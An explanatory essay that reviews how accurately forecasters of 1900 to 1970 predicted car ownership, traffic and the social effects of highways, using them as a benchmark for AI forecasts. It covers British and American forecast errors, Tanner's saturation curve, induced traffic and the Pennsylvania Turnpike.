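# How well forecasters foresaw the social effects of cars and highways, and what their record implies for AI

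## Cars, highways and what counts as a second-order effect

Between about 1900 and 1970, the private car went from a rich person's novelty to an ordinary possession in the United States and, somewhat later, in Britain. Throughout that period, people tried to predict how it would change society. Novelists imagined motorized cities, an industrial designer built a huge model of the America of 1960, government engineers counted traffic and mapped roads not yet built, and planners and sociologists argued over what would become of the town centre and the family. Most of the dates they had in mind have now passed, so a later study, called a retrospective assessment, can compare their forecasts with outcomes. Most forecasts about the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI) cannot be checked this way yet, and the record on cars is one of the longer ones available for judging how far to trust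 them.

Some of these predictions were adoption forecasts, about how many people would own or use a technology and when. Others were about the technology's effects. A first-order effect is what a technology does directly for its users, such as getting a driver to work faster. A second-order effect is a change in society that follows once many people have adapted to the first-order effect, such as suburbs built around driving. Raymond Bauer's 1969 book *Second-Order Consequences* was devoted to the idea.

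### From a faster trip to an emptier downtown

A clerk who works downtown and is willing to travel half an hour each way can live up to 5 miles out if the streetcar averages 10 miles an hour, including stops. The designer Norman Bel Geddes, in *Magic Motorways* (1940), gave the average speed of American traffic as 20 miles an hour. At that speed, the clerk can live up to 10 miles out by car. The area within reach grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the speed quadruples the area, from about 79 square miles to about 314.

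So far the only effect is the faster trip, which could simply give the clerk more time at home. If the clerk moves out to cheaper land instead, the clerk travels farther but saves no time. One such move changes very little, but tens of thousands give builders a reason to lay out subdivisions, and the resulting suburb is a second-order effect. Shops follow, because customers who live ten miles out and cannot find parking downtown will buy from a branch store near home. The central business district, the downtown area of offices, large shops and public buildings, then loses their trade.

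American highway officials described this chain of effects as it happened. In a 1939 report to Congress, Herbert Fairbank of the federal Bureau of Public Roads credited the motor vehicle with "the outward transfer of the homes of citizens with adequate income" (quoted in Weingroff, *Designating the Urban Interstates*, a history on the US Department of Transportation's website). In a second report, which reached Congress in 1944, Fairbank added that some large stores were following their customers outward, chain and branch stores were multiplying in the suburbs, and cities were losing taxable property value as a result.

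Neither passage was much of a forecast. Fairbank was describing what anyone in Baltimore, his home town, could already see. The Baltimore case also shows how easy it is to give the car too much credit when tracing a chain of effects like this one. Fairbank dated the departure of the city's better-off families from 1900, when the whole country had 8,000 cars, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997). Something else must have started the movement, most likely the electric streetcar and the suburban train, and the car then enlarged it.

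Later effects in the chain can also add to earlier ones. Fairbank noted in 1939 that every new highway near a city immediately encouraged house-building. The people in the new houses drive, and some of their driving is induced traffic, which is driving that happens on a new or widened road only because someone built or widened it.

*The impending motor age* (1963), the Steering Group's chapter in a British government study of town traffic, drew a similar line between kinds of effect. It called the flood of vehicles on streets and highways a direct consequence of rising car ownership. It included the growth of every industry that serves motorists and the cost of importing their fuel among the indirect consequences. Congestion is a borderline case, because no single driver causes it, but it can occur without anyone moving house or changing where they shop.

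### Motorization and the road programmes

The American figures in the table come from the Federal Highway Administration. The British figure for 1909 comes from the RAC Foundation's *Number of cars in Britain at a record high* (2011). The other British figures come from ministers' written answers in Hansard, the record of Parliament. The 1930 figure is from a 1931 answer, and the last two are from a 1978 answer. The rates per 1,000 people are approximate and use census and official population figures.

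| Year | Cars, United States | Per 1,000 people | Cars, Britain | Per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 (Britain: 1909) | 458,000 | 5 | 53,000 | 1 |
| 1930 | 23.0 million | 190 | 1.06 million | 24 |
| 1950 | 40.3 million | 270 | 2.3 million | 46 |
| 1970 | 89.2 million | 440 | 11.8 million | 210 |

In the British series, the figures for 1950 and 1970 cover the whole United Kingdom, while the earlier ones leave out Northern Ireland, and the 1970 total includes vans licensed for private use, according to Hansard (1973). This is probably partly why the UK Parliament's *Four wheels good, two legs bad* gives only 10 million cars for 1970. A gap that large can change whether an adoption forecast looks good or bad.

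American car registrations fell from 23.1 million in 1929 to 20.7 million in 1933, and again from 29.6 million in 1941 to 25.6 million in 1944, so anyone forecasting during the Depression or the war had a falling trend to extrapolate. British forecasters, unlike American ones, could look to a country with more cars per person. The Steering Group reckoned that North America was "broadly speaking, a generation further into the Motor Age", and warned readers not to assume that Britain would turn out differently. By cars per head the lead was longer, since Britain in 1963 had roughly 140 cars per 1,000 people, about the same as the United States in 1925. The group also thought North America was closer to saturation, the point at which everyone who wants a car has one. Forecasters quantify this as the saturation level, the ceiling they assume ownership per person will approach.

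Large-scale road-building came well after the car. In 1938 Congress asked the Bureau of Public Roads to study up to six transcontinental toll superhighways, and it received the bureau's report in April 1939. President Franklin Roosevelt appointed a committee to study the subject further in 1941 and sent its report to Congress in January 1944. That December Congress authorized a National System of Interstate Highways of up to 40,000 miles, but provided no dedicated money for it. The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 provided the money, with the federal government paying 90 percent of the cost. Holmes recalled in *How We Got Here* that work began in earnest only then. The interstates were to be expressways, which have no crossings at grade and can be entered only at interchanges. Americans also call these roads freeways, and the British call them motorways. Britain opened its first, a bypass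 of about eight miles around Preston in Lancashire, in December 1958, and the first long stretch of the M1, between the edge of London and the Midlands, in November 1959.

### Who made the forecasts

Writers and designers worked for an audience or a client, and Bel Geddes had both. General Motors commissioned his Futurama, a vast moving-chair exhibit for the New York World's Fair. Five million people saw it in the summer of 1939, many after queuing for more than an hour for a sixteen-minute ride. In *Magic Motorways* (1940), Bel Geddes explained how the exhibit's road system would work and what would follow from it. The book describes cars that steer themselves, lanes for 100 miles an hour and a drive from San Francisco to New York in a day. Bel Geddes called the system's date of 1960 arbitrary and said that engineers could build it at once. He also claimed that "automobiles are in no way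 responsible for our traffic problem" and blamed the problem entirely on the roads, a view to which a car manufacturer had little reason to object.

Highway engineers had a budget to justify and, by the late 1930s, far better data than anyone else. Thomas MacDonald ran the federal roads agency from 1919 to 1953, with Fairbank as his top assistant, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Thomas H. MacDonald on Toll Roads*. From 1935 the states used federal money to send crews to drive every mile of rural highway, count the vehicles, weigh a sample of the trucks and ask drivers where they had come from and were going. Fairbank wrote *Toll Roads and Free Roads* (1939) from the surveys of 46 states. In answer to Congress's question, as recorded in the Bureau of Public Roads catalogue entry, it found that tolls would not pay for a 14,336-mile network costing $2.9 billion, because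 few people drove across the continent and most trips were short. Fairbank and MacDonald then went further and proposed a toll-free system of 26,700 miles, with expressways running into the middle of the large cities, where the surveys had found the worst congestion. The counting was careful, but the people who predicted the need for the roads worked for the agency that would oversee building them.

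City planners advised governments on how to use land, and usually had less money and power than the engineers. Roosevelt's National Interregional Highway Committee consisted of MacDonald, two state highway chiefs, a former governor and three men from planning bodies. But Weingroff writes that two of the three planning men dropped out of active work, leaving Harland Bartholomew, the city planner of St. Louis, and that Fairbank again did the drafting. The committee's report, *Interregional Highways* (1944), recommended a 33,920-mile national network and set out principles for routing it through cities. The committee expected the network, 1 percent of the country's roads and streets, to carry at least 20 percent of the traffic. Holmes, a federal highway official whom the committee had thanked for help with the report, later called it the most significant document in American highway history.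 He also conceded that engineers had done most of the early urban transport planning, and described a 1962 conference at which architects complained that engineers wanted them only for cosmetic work.

*Traffic in Towns* (1963), a study led by the planner Colin Buchanan inside Britain's Ministry of Transport, examined what full car ownership would do to British towns and how they might be redesigned to cope. The volume opens with the shorter *Report of the Steering Group*, in which the outside advisers Crowther, Holford and colleagues (1963) explained that they could go further in drawing conclusions for public policy than might be proper for a team of officials. A forecast from inside a ministry may therefore leave out conclusions that its officials had reached, and the absence of a forecast may not mean that they foresaw nothing.

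Social scientists, mostly sociologists and economists, held university posts and worked on foundation grants or for official inquiries, rather than building roads or selling cars. William Ogburn of the University of Chicago, for instance, directed the research for President Herbert Hoover's committee on social trends, which reported in 1933. Their job was usually to document changes that had already begun, so they had good evidence about households and communities but fewer occasions to make predictions with numbers and dates.

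### How to judge a forecast

A prediction of a social effect can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so it needs separate tests for existence (whether the effect occurred), direction (whether things moved the way the forecaster said they would), size (whether the change was about as large as predicted) and timing (whether it came when predicted).

Many forecasts are too vague to be scored on all four points. The Steering Group wrote in 1963 that car-owners would be a majority of British voters "before very long" and that governments would pay increasing attention to their wishes. That gives an effect and a direction, but no size and only a vague date. It is fair to leave the missing points blank, since a forecaster who gives no number cannot get the number right. The Buchanan Report's *Increase in the numbers of vehicles* (1963) forecast 19 million cars in Great Britain by 1980.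 This adoption forecast has a horizon (the time between a forecast and the date it refers to) of 17 years, and anyone with the registration figures can score it. A forecaster can also express size as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1 percent change in another. If the elasticity of driving with respect to road length were 0.5, then 10 percent more road would go with about 5 percent more driving.

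A prediction can pass one test and fail the others, as an invented case shows. Suppose a journalist in 1925 predicts that the car will transform downtown shopping in an imaginary city, with motorists driving in from the countryside and downtown stores selling a tenth more by 1930. Instead, sales hold steady until 1950 and then fall by half over fifteen years, as customers drive to new stores at the edge of town. The car did transform downtown shopping, so the prediction passes on existence. It fails on direction because sales fell, on size because the change was five times as large as predicted, and on timing because nothing happened until twenty years after the stated date. A lenient judge would still count the prediction as a hit, but a merchant who had built a bigger downtown store because of it would not. Published hit rates, meaning the share of scoreable predictions that came true under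 a stated scoring rule, therefore depend heavily on how strict the rule is.

The fifth question is whether anyone acted on the forecast, which is separate from whether it was accurate. The National Interregional Highway Committee said that earlier road-builders had anticipated the growth of traffic "too late", but added that foresight would not have helped them much because they lacked the legal powers and public support to buy wider strips of land in advance. Action can also change the outcome. Buchanan's team drew its curves of future vehicle numbers on the assumption that no government would impose drastic restrictions, so a shortfall caused by such restrictions would not have counted against the curves.

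A week after the release of *Interregional Highways*, MacDonald told the American Society of Civil Engineers that the new roads could do cities more good than any tool yet devised if people planned them intelligently, but might otherwise produce "disappointing, if not actually bad, effects". The committee had recommended metropolitan authorities to do that planning across city and county lines. Congress took up the road network within the year, but did not make federal road money in urban areas depend on continuing, cooperative planning by states and local governments until 1962. That rule took effect in July 1965, nine years after the 1956 Act funded construction.

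## Forecasts of how many cars and how much traffic

In 1944 the National Interregional Highway Committee conceded that road-builders had anticipated the growth of traffic too late. It was explaining why the most important roads in the United States were also among the most out of date. The states had improved these roads first because they were important, making limited improvements along the existing routes and planning to do better once the rest of the system had caught up. Many of those early improvements were "still embarrassingly sound" in 1944, but the roads were too narrow and crooked for the traffic that used them.

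The committee thought the mistake pardonable because engineers of the early 1920s would have found the alignments that fast cars need "fantastic". It also claimed that foresight would not have won the engineers wider strips of land anyway. That claim is hard to test, and the committee's chairman, MacDonald, had run the federal roads agency for the whole period. Roosevelt's covering message gives the claim some support, though. In 1944 he was still asking Congress for more study of how to acquire land for highways, and he told of a farmer whom a jury had awarded the value of an entire farm for one narrow strip of it.

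Traffic is the number of vehicles multiplied by the average distance each one travels, and most predictions about cars depend on it. It affects how many lanes a road needs, how many houses stand in the way, how much exhaust people breathe and whether a shop can survive on customers who drive. Someone who expected the car to remain a luxury had no reason to think about any of this. Button and Pearman's *The theory and practice of car ownership forecasting* made the same point about Britain in the 1970s: the government's forecast of car numbers would shape its transport building for the rest of the century.

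### Thirty years of British underestimates

British forecasters of the 1920s to the 1950s nearly always expected too few cars. *Car Ownership Forecasting* (Allanson, 1982) collects the main cases from earlier histories. In 1927 the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the industry's trade body, predicted that the number of cars would level off at 1 million, and by 1929 it had raised the figure to 1.25 million. Britain had that many cars by 1934 and over 2 million when the Second World War began.

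The Ministry of Transport did no better after the war. In 1945 it estimated that by 1965 traffic would be 75 percent above its 1933 level in towns and 45 percent above it in the country. Vehicle numbers are not quite the same as traffic, but they had nearly doubled from their 1933 level by 1950. In 1954 the ministry told highway authorities to plan for 75 percent more traffic by 1974, and the number of vehicles had grown by that much by 1962. Its 1957 forecast of 8 million vehicles in 1960 was a million too low. In 1959 it forecast 12.5 million vehicles for 1969, a figure that Britain passed in 1964.

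Allanson traced the pre-war mistakes to an assumption that working-class families could not afford a car and did not much want one. But the price of a new car fell by more than half between 1920 and 1928, and by another third over the next ten years. Sales grew through most of the Depression because the south of England was expanding while other regions were not. A forecaster working from national income figures would have predicted stagnation. In the 1950s forecasters overlooked hire purchase. They also had trouble with company cars, at a time when businesses owned or helped to finance at least half of all vehicles.

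These errors affected public housing. In a passage that Allanson quotes, the historian William Plowden noted that councils building it provided garages and roads on the assumption that a car was a luxury.

### Tanner's curve

J. C. Tanner of the government's Road Research Laboratory put British forecasting on a more systematic footing in 1958. Comparing areas of the United States and Britain, he noticed that places with more cars per person had slower growth in car ownership. If growth falls steadily as ownership rises, it must reach zero at some level, and that level is the saturation level. Written as an equation, the proportional growth rate is

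growth rate = k(1 − y/S)

where y is the number of cars per person, S is the saturation level and k is a constant. The solution is a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S:

y(t) = S / (1 + ((S − y0)/y0)e^(−kt))

Here y0 is ownership in the starting year and t is the number of years since then. The forecaster needs starting ownership, the starting growth rate (equal to k(1 − y0/S)), and the saturation level. The first two come from registrations, while the third is a judgement about a situation nobody has yet seen.

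Suppose a country has 0.12 cars per person, slightly fewer than Britain had in 1963, and ownership is growing by 8 percent a year. If the saturation level is 0.45 cars per person, k is 0.08/(1 − 0.12/0.45), or about 0.109. If the saturation level is 0.60, k is 0.10. The table shows the forecasts for both levels and for a case with slower initial growth.

| Starting growth per year | Saturation level | Cars per person after 18 years | After 48 years |
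|---|---|---|---|
| 8 percent | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 8 percent | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| 6 percent | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

Raising the saturation level by a third increases the forecast by only 11 percent after 18 years, but by 31 percent after 48. Cutting the starting growth rate from 8 to 6 percent lowers the 18-year forecast by 15 percent and the 48-year forecast by only 4 percent. A forecaster who mistakes a boom for normal growth will therefore make errors in the medium term, while an error in the saturation level may not become apparent for a generation.

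The method treats ownership as depending only on time, so the forecaster doesn't have to forecast incomes but does have to assume that they will go on rising roughly as before. Its weak point was the estimated ceiling on ownership. The laboratory plotted each county's growth rate in a given year against its level of ownership, fitted a line and read off the level at which growth would reach zero. Button and Pearman reported that the estimate depended heavily on the year of the data and tended to rise when the laboratory repeated the exercise with newer figures. They also objected that no theory explained why ownership should stop at that level, or at any other. The laboratory later turned to a looser approach, which considered how many people would eventually hold a licence and what had happened in other countries.

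By February 1975 the official saturation level was 0.45 cars per person, according to Hansard (1976). Britain went slightly above that in the 2000s. Tanner (1977) found the plain logistic curve "not to be sufficiently general", because growth in Britain had slowed abruptly while other evidence suggested that saturation was still some way off. His replacement curve gave lower forecasts up to 1985. For later years, its forecasts could be higher or lower than the old ones, depending on the saturation level chosen.

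### The British forecasts of 1960 to 1974

In 1977 a member of the House of Lords asked the government to compare the laboratory's forecasts with the actual figures. The table is based on the answer in Hansard (1977), which covers Great Britain and gives traffic in billions of vehicle-kilometres.

| Year forecast | Forecast made in | Cars (millions) | All motor vehicles (millions) | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
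| 1965 | 1962 | 8.5 | 13.5 | – |
| | 1965 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 158 |
| | **Actual** | **8.9** | **12.9** | **163** |
| 1970 | 1960 | – | 17 | – |
| | 1962 | 11.9 | 17.8 | – |
| | 1965 | 13.6 | 17.9 | 219 |
| | 1969 | 12.4 | 16.0 | 213 |
| | **Actual** | **11.5** | **15.0** | **207** |
| 1975 | 1962 | 15.3 | 21.8 | – |
| | 1965 | 18.2 | 22.6 | 280 |
| | 1969 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 270 |
| | 1972 | 14.7 | 18.1 | 258 |
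| | 1974 (central) | 14.1 | 17.6 | 257 |
| | **Actual** | **13.7** | **17.5** | **241** |

All eleven forecasts of total vehicles were too high. The worst, made in 1965 for 1975, overestimated total vehicles by 29 percent and cars by 33 percent. Before these forecasts, British forecasters had underestimated the number of vehicles for thirty years.

The later errors probably came more from the growth rate that forecasters put into the curve than from the curve's form. Tanner's first forecast, from a 1957 base, gave 16.4 million vehicles for 1975, as Allanson noted. That was only 6 percent too low at a horizon of 18 years, and closer than any forecast the laboratory produced in the 1960s. Vehicle numbers had shot up in between, and forecasters most likely used the boom's growth rate as the curve's starting rate, which is the input that matters most over ten or fifteen years.

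The 1962 forecast went wrong for a different reason. Its figure for cars in 1970 was within 4 percent of the actual number, but it predicted 5.9 million other vehicles, and there were 3.5 million. Most of the difference was probably motorcycles, which many households gave up when they could afford a car.

Traffic forecasts were more accurate than vehicle forecasts, partly by luck. The 1965 forecast of traffic in 1975 was 16 percent too high, a little over half the error in the vehicle forecast. The forecasters expected too many vehicles and too little driving in each, so the two errors partly cancelled out. Their forecasts implied about 12,400 kilometres per vehicle, but the actual figure was about 13,800.

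The 1963 Buchanan Report took its numbers from Tanner's work and from American experience. It forecast 27 million vehicles by 1980, 19 million of them cars, and perhaps 40 million by 2010, 30 million of them cars. Buchanan's team wrote in The Buchanan Report's *Increase in traffic* (1963) that most earlier studies had underestimated the motor vehicle, and that it preferred to risk a slight overestimate. It considered 25 million vehicles "virtually certain" if the population grew as expected, but gave no year.

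The forecast of 27 million vehicles in Britain for 1980 was about 40 percent too high, as about 19 million were licensed that year. Britain had 17.5 million vehicles in 1975, after adding 4.6 million in ten years, and would have had to add another 9.5 million in five years to meet the forecast.

The 2010 forecast was more accurate. Great Britain had about 34 million licensed vehicles that year, including about 28 million cars. Buchanan's team had forecast 40 million vehicles, using an official projection of 74 million people, but the population was about 61 million. The team had forecast 540 vehicles per 1,000 people, and the actual figure was roughly 560. Although this was close to the eventual level of ownership, the team was badly wrong about the timing, because it expected nearly half of the increase to come within ten years. It also got the mix wrong again, forecasting too few cars per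 person and too many other vehicles.

The report forecast that traffic would more than treble in a little over twenty years. Traffic grew by 48 percent between 1965 and 1975, and at that rate it would take about 28 years to treble.

The laboratory's most successful long forecast was Tanner's *Forecasts vehicles and traffic Great Britain 1974 revision* (1974), which took account of the energy crisis. It predicted about 29 million vehicles in 2000, 25 million of them cars. The licensing totals for that year were about 29 million and 24 million. One good result does not vindicate a method that its inventor dropped three years later, but it shows that forecasting 26 years ahead was not hopeless. Britain was also much further along the growth curve in 1974 than in 1962, so there was less growth left to misjudge.

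### Chicago's forecast from land use

American cities based their traffic forecasts on land use. One example is the Chicago Area Transportation Study, which began work in 1955. Hamburg explained in *Land Use Projections For Predicting Future Traffic* that traffic is movement between different uses of land, and that those uses change slowly. If planners know where the homes, factories and shops will be in 1980, they can estimate the trips between them.

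Hamburg and his colleagues recorded land use in each of 582 zones, then estimated how many residents and workers each zone could hold if builders filled its vacant land. They calculated that the whole area could hold about 9.2 million people, compared with the 5.2 million living there in 1956. Finally, they divided the area's forecast growth in population and jobs through 1980 among the zones according to spare capacity and ease of access. The job forecasts came from a model of what each industry bought from the others. Hoch's *Forecasting Economic Activity for the Chicago Region* describes that work, which included an attempt to predict car registrations.

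"Forecast is a fearsome word," Hamburg began, and he pointed out a circularity in the method. The planners were using a forecast of where people would settle to decide where the new roads should go, but where people settled would depend partly on those roads. He expected the problem to stay small as long as the new roads did not favour some sides of the city much more than others.

The resulting plan, adopted in 1962, mainly covered Cook and DuPage Counties, according to *Prior Plans*, a page by CMAP, the region's present planning agency. The plan's horizon year was 1980, 24 years after the planners' 1956 survey.

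A forecast that combines separate estimates of people, jobs and cars can get the total right even when the parts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a planner expects 25 percent too many people and 20 percent too few cars per person, the forecast number of cars is exactly right, since 1.25 times 0.80 is 1. Anyone who checked only the total would miss both errors. Yet a city with fewer people and more cars per person needs different roads, schools, sewers and bus services from one with more people and fewer cars per person. For predicting second-order effects, the composition of the traffic can matter as much as its volume.

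### Forecasts for single roads

Most traffic forecasts cover one road over the next few years, and until recently hardly anyone checked them afterward. A study for the National Cooperative Highway Research Program, published in 2020, compared forecasts for 1,291 projects in six American states and four European countries with traffic counts taken after the projects opened. McCahill's *How reliable are traffic forecasts?* reports that the forecasts were too high or too low by an average of about 17 percent, down from about 28 percent in the 1990s. The best current models were off by 14 percent on average and some of the worst by 32 percent. Simply extending past traffic counts gave an average error of 22 percent, which was better than some of the elaborate models.

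About 95 percent of the forecasts were accurate to within half a lane, so the error would seldom have changed how many lanes the road needed. This was a fairly easy test, because many of the projects only resurfaced an existing road, where the forecaster starts with a count of the traffic already there. One agency supplied 44 percent of the sample, and nine projects in ten opened in 2003 or later. The sample therefore provides little evidence of how well engineers in the 1950s forecast traffic on roads that did not yet exist. On projects that added capacity, traffic was slightly higher than forecast, possibly because of induced traffic.

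The errors also changed direction, with traffic on average higher than forecast on projects that opened before 2003 and lower on later ones. The recession that began in 2008 explains part of the change, since each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with about 3 percent less traffic. Adjusting for the recession moves the average count for the whole sample from 6 percent below forecast to 1 percent above, but a shift around 2003 remains.

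### Why the errors changed sign

American driving grew nearly twelvefold between 1945 and 2005, or 4.2 percent a year, and then stopped growing for about eight years. Polzin's *Vehicle-Miles Traveled* listed several reasons why the growth might have stopped: most women who were going to take paid jobs had done so, most people who wanted a car had one, and fewer bus passengers and pedestrians were left to switch to driving. Highway plans from the 1990s, which had extended the old trend and predicted gridlock, soon looked wrong.

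The federal government also projected too much driving. Sundquist (2013), in *New travel demand projections are due from U.S. DOT*, checked the 20-year projections in six of the department's reports to Congress, going back to 1999. All 61 yearly figures that he could compare with actual driving were too high. The 1999 report's projection for 2012 was more than 22 percent too high, and a report released in 2012 was almost 11 percent too high for that same year. Because the 61 figures come from six overlapping forecasts that missed the same change in driving, it would be fairer to count them as one large mistake repeated for over a decade. The repetition is still striking, because each new report started from a lower base but projected nearly the same growth as before.

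British forecasts switched between too high and too low more than once. After the overestimates of the 1960s and early 1970s, the Department of Transport became cautious, and traffic then began to grow quickly again. Figures in Hansard (1989) show that traffic growth exceeded the department's high forecast in four of the five years from 1984 to 1988. Over the five years traffic grew by 27 percent, against 16 percent in the high forecasts. Later forecasts were too high again. Lyons and Goodwin (2014) reported in *Grow, peak or plateau*, a record of an expert meeting in London, that officials had been revising car traffic forecasts downwards since about 1989. By 2012 the chair of the Transport Planning Society was calling the forecasts "now so far from reality that there must be an urgent review" (quoted in Goodwin, 2012, *Due diligence, traffic forecasts and pensions*).

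Official forecasters of the 1970s and early 1980s assumed that car use would reach saturation around 2010. Car travel per person did level off at about that time. The experts at the London meeting disagreed about whether people were travelling as much as they wanted, or whether crowded roads, parking rules and the recession were holding them back. If the second explanation is right, the forecasters predicted the date correctly, but for the wrong reason.

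Early forecasts of cars and traffic were mostly too low and later ones mostly too high, but the British reversals suggest that this had less to do with the period than with forecasters' delay in adjusting to changes in growth. McCahill (2017), in *U.S. DOT*, reported that the US Department of Transportation had reached the same view of the forecasts it receives from states, which predicted too little driving when driving was growing fast and too much when it was slowing. Many states had waited to see whether a change would last before adding it to their models. This is sensible in any one year, but it makes errors run in the same direction for a long time. Buchanan's team, by contrast, had learned from its predecessors' underestimates and leaned toward higher forecasts just as growth was about to slow.

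Official forecasts have since become much more modest. The Federal Highway Administration's latest, FHWA (2025), projects that American driving will grow by 0.7 percent a year to 2043, compared with 2.0 percent a year between 1989 and 2019. Its range of 0.5 to 1.0 percent reflects only different assumptions about the economy, although the agency also names remote work and self-driving cars as sources of uncertainty.

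The British government now publishes a set of scenarios. In those of December 2022, traffic in England and Wales grows by 8 to 54 percent between 2025 and 2060, with 22 percent in the core scenario, according to the RAC Foundation's *Traffic expected to grow under all scenarios, DfT* (2023). A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Road Traffic* (2026) indicates that no new projections are due in 2026. The Department for Transport's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain*, published in May 2026, puts traffic in 2025, the scenarios' starting year, at 342.6 billion vehicle miles, 1.2 percent more than in 2019. Van traffic was 10 percent higher than in 2019, and car traffic was 0.2 percent lower.

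## Forecasts of the traffic that new roads would create

A national forecast of car numbers can take the road network as given, but a forecast for one new road has to account for how the road itself changes how much people drive and where. Hamburg had pointed out a similar circularity in Chicago's land-use forecasts.

### How a new road fills up

Suppose the morning drive into a city takes 45 minutes, and engineers widen the road so that it takes 30. Drivers on parallel streets switch to the wider road. People who had been leaving home at six to avoid the rush go back to leaving at half past seven, and some train and bus passengers start to drive. *A Century of Fighting Traffic Congestion in Los Angeles* (Wachs, Chesney and Hwang, 2020) explains that the economist Anthony Downs called these three movements the "triple convergence". It can begin within weeks because nobody has to change jobs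 or move house.

Next, people start making longer trips. A family tries a bigger shop ten miles away, or someone takes a job across town that used to be out of reach. Over several years, builders put houses on land that the road has made convenient, and the residents drive too. Each added trip slows traffic a little, until the delay is bad enough to discourage more driving. *Generated Traffic and Induced Travel* (Litman, 2025) describes congestion as tending toward an equilibrium for this reason.

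Only some of this driving is new. Drivers who change their route or hour add traffic to the widened road but remove it from another street or time of day, so that traffic is only diverted. Former train passengers, longer trips and the residents of new houses add miles that nobody drove before. People often use the term induced traffic for both new and diverted traffic. *Induced Travel*, an undated Federal Highway Administration guide, notes the term's wide use for the increase in traffic soon after a highway opens, an increase that includes diverted cars.

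A traffic count on a new road includes both the traffic the road created and the traffic it drew from other streets. If a new expressway carries 40,000 vehicles a day, and counts on the old parallel streets have fallen by 25,000, at most 15,000 of the vehicles are new to the corridor. In a growing region, some of those would have appeared anyway. Finding out whether the road has relieved the city's traffic requires counts on all the roads, continued until the new houses are built.

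### Early warnings

Observers noted in 1900 and 1907 that new roads create traffic, and the effect came up at the National Conference on City Planning in 1916. In 1925 the St. Louis planner Harland Bartholomew described it in the *Transactions* of the American Society of Civil Engineers, including drivers who changed their route or hour as well as people making new trips. Hardly anyone measured the effect, however.

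In the 1920s C. A. Dykstra, secretary of the Los Angeles City Club, wrote that downtown "traffic will increase to the saturation point no matter what facilities are provided". He was arguing against a subway, because he thought it would make the centre denser and no less congested, and he wanted traffic regulation instead. By 1941 he had made an exception for freeways because their purpose was to relieve congestion. Miller McClintock, who wrote the city's model traffic ordinance, had once thought that wider streets would merely attract more vehicles, but he came to believe that cities had to provide more room for them. Wachs and colleagues note that the car maker Studebaker had begun to fund McClintock's research institute in the meantime.

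The county's planners were more candid in 1943. Their plan, *Freeways for the Region*, predicted that drivers would lose the time they gained on a freeway to worse congestion downtown, and described cars backing up onto the freeway. The planners thought the region might avoid this if the county's population levelled off at 6 million, but it has since passed 10 million. They recommended the freeways despite their prediction, which was right about the existence and direction of the effect but gave no size or date to test.

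Federal engineers also knew of the effect. In a November 1934 speech to state highway officials, reprinted by the Federal Highway Administration, MacDonald recalled the "great waves of new traffic" that had followed improvements to the main roads. He warned that no such waves would follow on minor roads, so officials could not count on future growth to justify overbuilding them. The 1939 report *Toll Roads and Free Roads* linked new highways to house-building, which it said then overloaded the road and made the next improvement far too expensive. According to the Federal Highway Administration, the report's remedy was to buy wide strips of land early and limit access to the road.

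Few people allowed for induced traffic when they decided which roads to build. The best explanation is that it complicated a consensus that had formed by the 1920s. Engineers and officials favoured travel by car and were committed to adding road space for as long as traffic grew to fill it. Anyone who held that view would see a new road filling up as a success and a reason to build another. MacDonald's 1934 speech fits this explanation well, since he treated later traffic growth as something that could make an oversized road look wise. The influence of money is harder to judge. McClintock's change of mind coincided with a new sponsor, but no one has shown that Dykstra's did.

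### The Pennsylvania Turnpike

The best-known failure to predict traffic on a new road concerns the Pennsylvania Turnpike, a 160-mile toll expressway through the mountains between the Pittsburgh and Harrisburg areas. The federal report *Toll Roads and Free Roads* predicted 715 vehicles a day on the Pittsburgh–Carlisle corridor, which included most of the route. The state's Turnpike Commission expected 1.3 million vehicles a year, or about 3,500 a day. The road opened on October 1, 1940, and carried 2.4 million vehicles in its first year, or about 6,600 a day. In *The Pennsylvania Turnpike Turns 75*, Weingroff (2015) calls the federal forecast one of the most embarrassing mistakes in the highway agency's history.

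The 6,600 is about nine times the forecast of 715, but the two numbers probably measure different things. To judge toll revenue, the bureau estimated how many vehicles the section would carry, starting from its surveys of drivers' trips and allowing for the free roads nearby. The 2.4 million includes everyone who used any part of the turnpike. In the last three months of 1940, about 565,000 vehicles paid $562,000 in tolls, or roughly a dollar each. A car paid $1.50 to go the whole way, or $2.25 for a round trip, and trucks paid $3 to $10, so many drivers must have gone only part of the way.

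MacDonald put the turnpike's average traffic at 3,000 to 4,000 vehicles a day in 1947. By this fairer measure, the federal forecast was still too low by a factor of four to six.

Sightseers account for little of the error. Traffic ran at 10,000 vehicles a day for the first two weeks, according to Old Cars Weekly's *Pennsylvania turnpike paved the way for today's interstates part II*, and on the first Sunday 27,000 vehicles jammed the exits. But two weeks at 10,000 a day comes to only about 6 percent of the first year's total. The post-war boom, which almost no one foresaw, came too late to explain the turnpike's first-year traffic.

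A misjudgement of what drivers would pay explains much more. The turnpike cut the trip between Pittsburgh and Harrisburg from six hours in good weather to less than three, and the total climb from 13,000 feet to under 4,000, according to American Heritage. A motorist who paid $1.50 to save three hours was paying 50 cents for each hour saved. Truckers had even more reason to pay, because the free roads had gradients of nearly 10 percent, compared with 3 percent on the turnpike. According to the U.S. Bureau of Public Roads' *Progress and Feasibility of Toll Roads* (1955), trucks made up a fifth of the turnpike's vehicles in 1953 and paid 57 percent of its tolls, while on the five other major toll roads they were less than a tenth of the traffic. Most of that freight would presumably have crossed the mountains without the turnpike.

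The commission's estimate supports the same conclusion. Before the road opened, its planners expected several times as much traffic as the bureau did. Unless they had assumed a great deal of new driving, most of the gap between the two forecasts came from different views about who would leave the free roads and pay a toll. First-year traffic exceeded the commission's own forecast by 1.1 million vehicles. Induced traffic, in the narrow sense of new trips, is more likely to be found in that excess, though some of those vehicles were surely diverted from the free roads too. Only counts on the free roads before and after the opening could show how many were diverted and how many were new.

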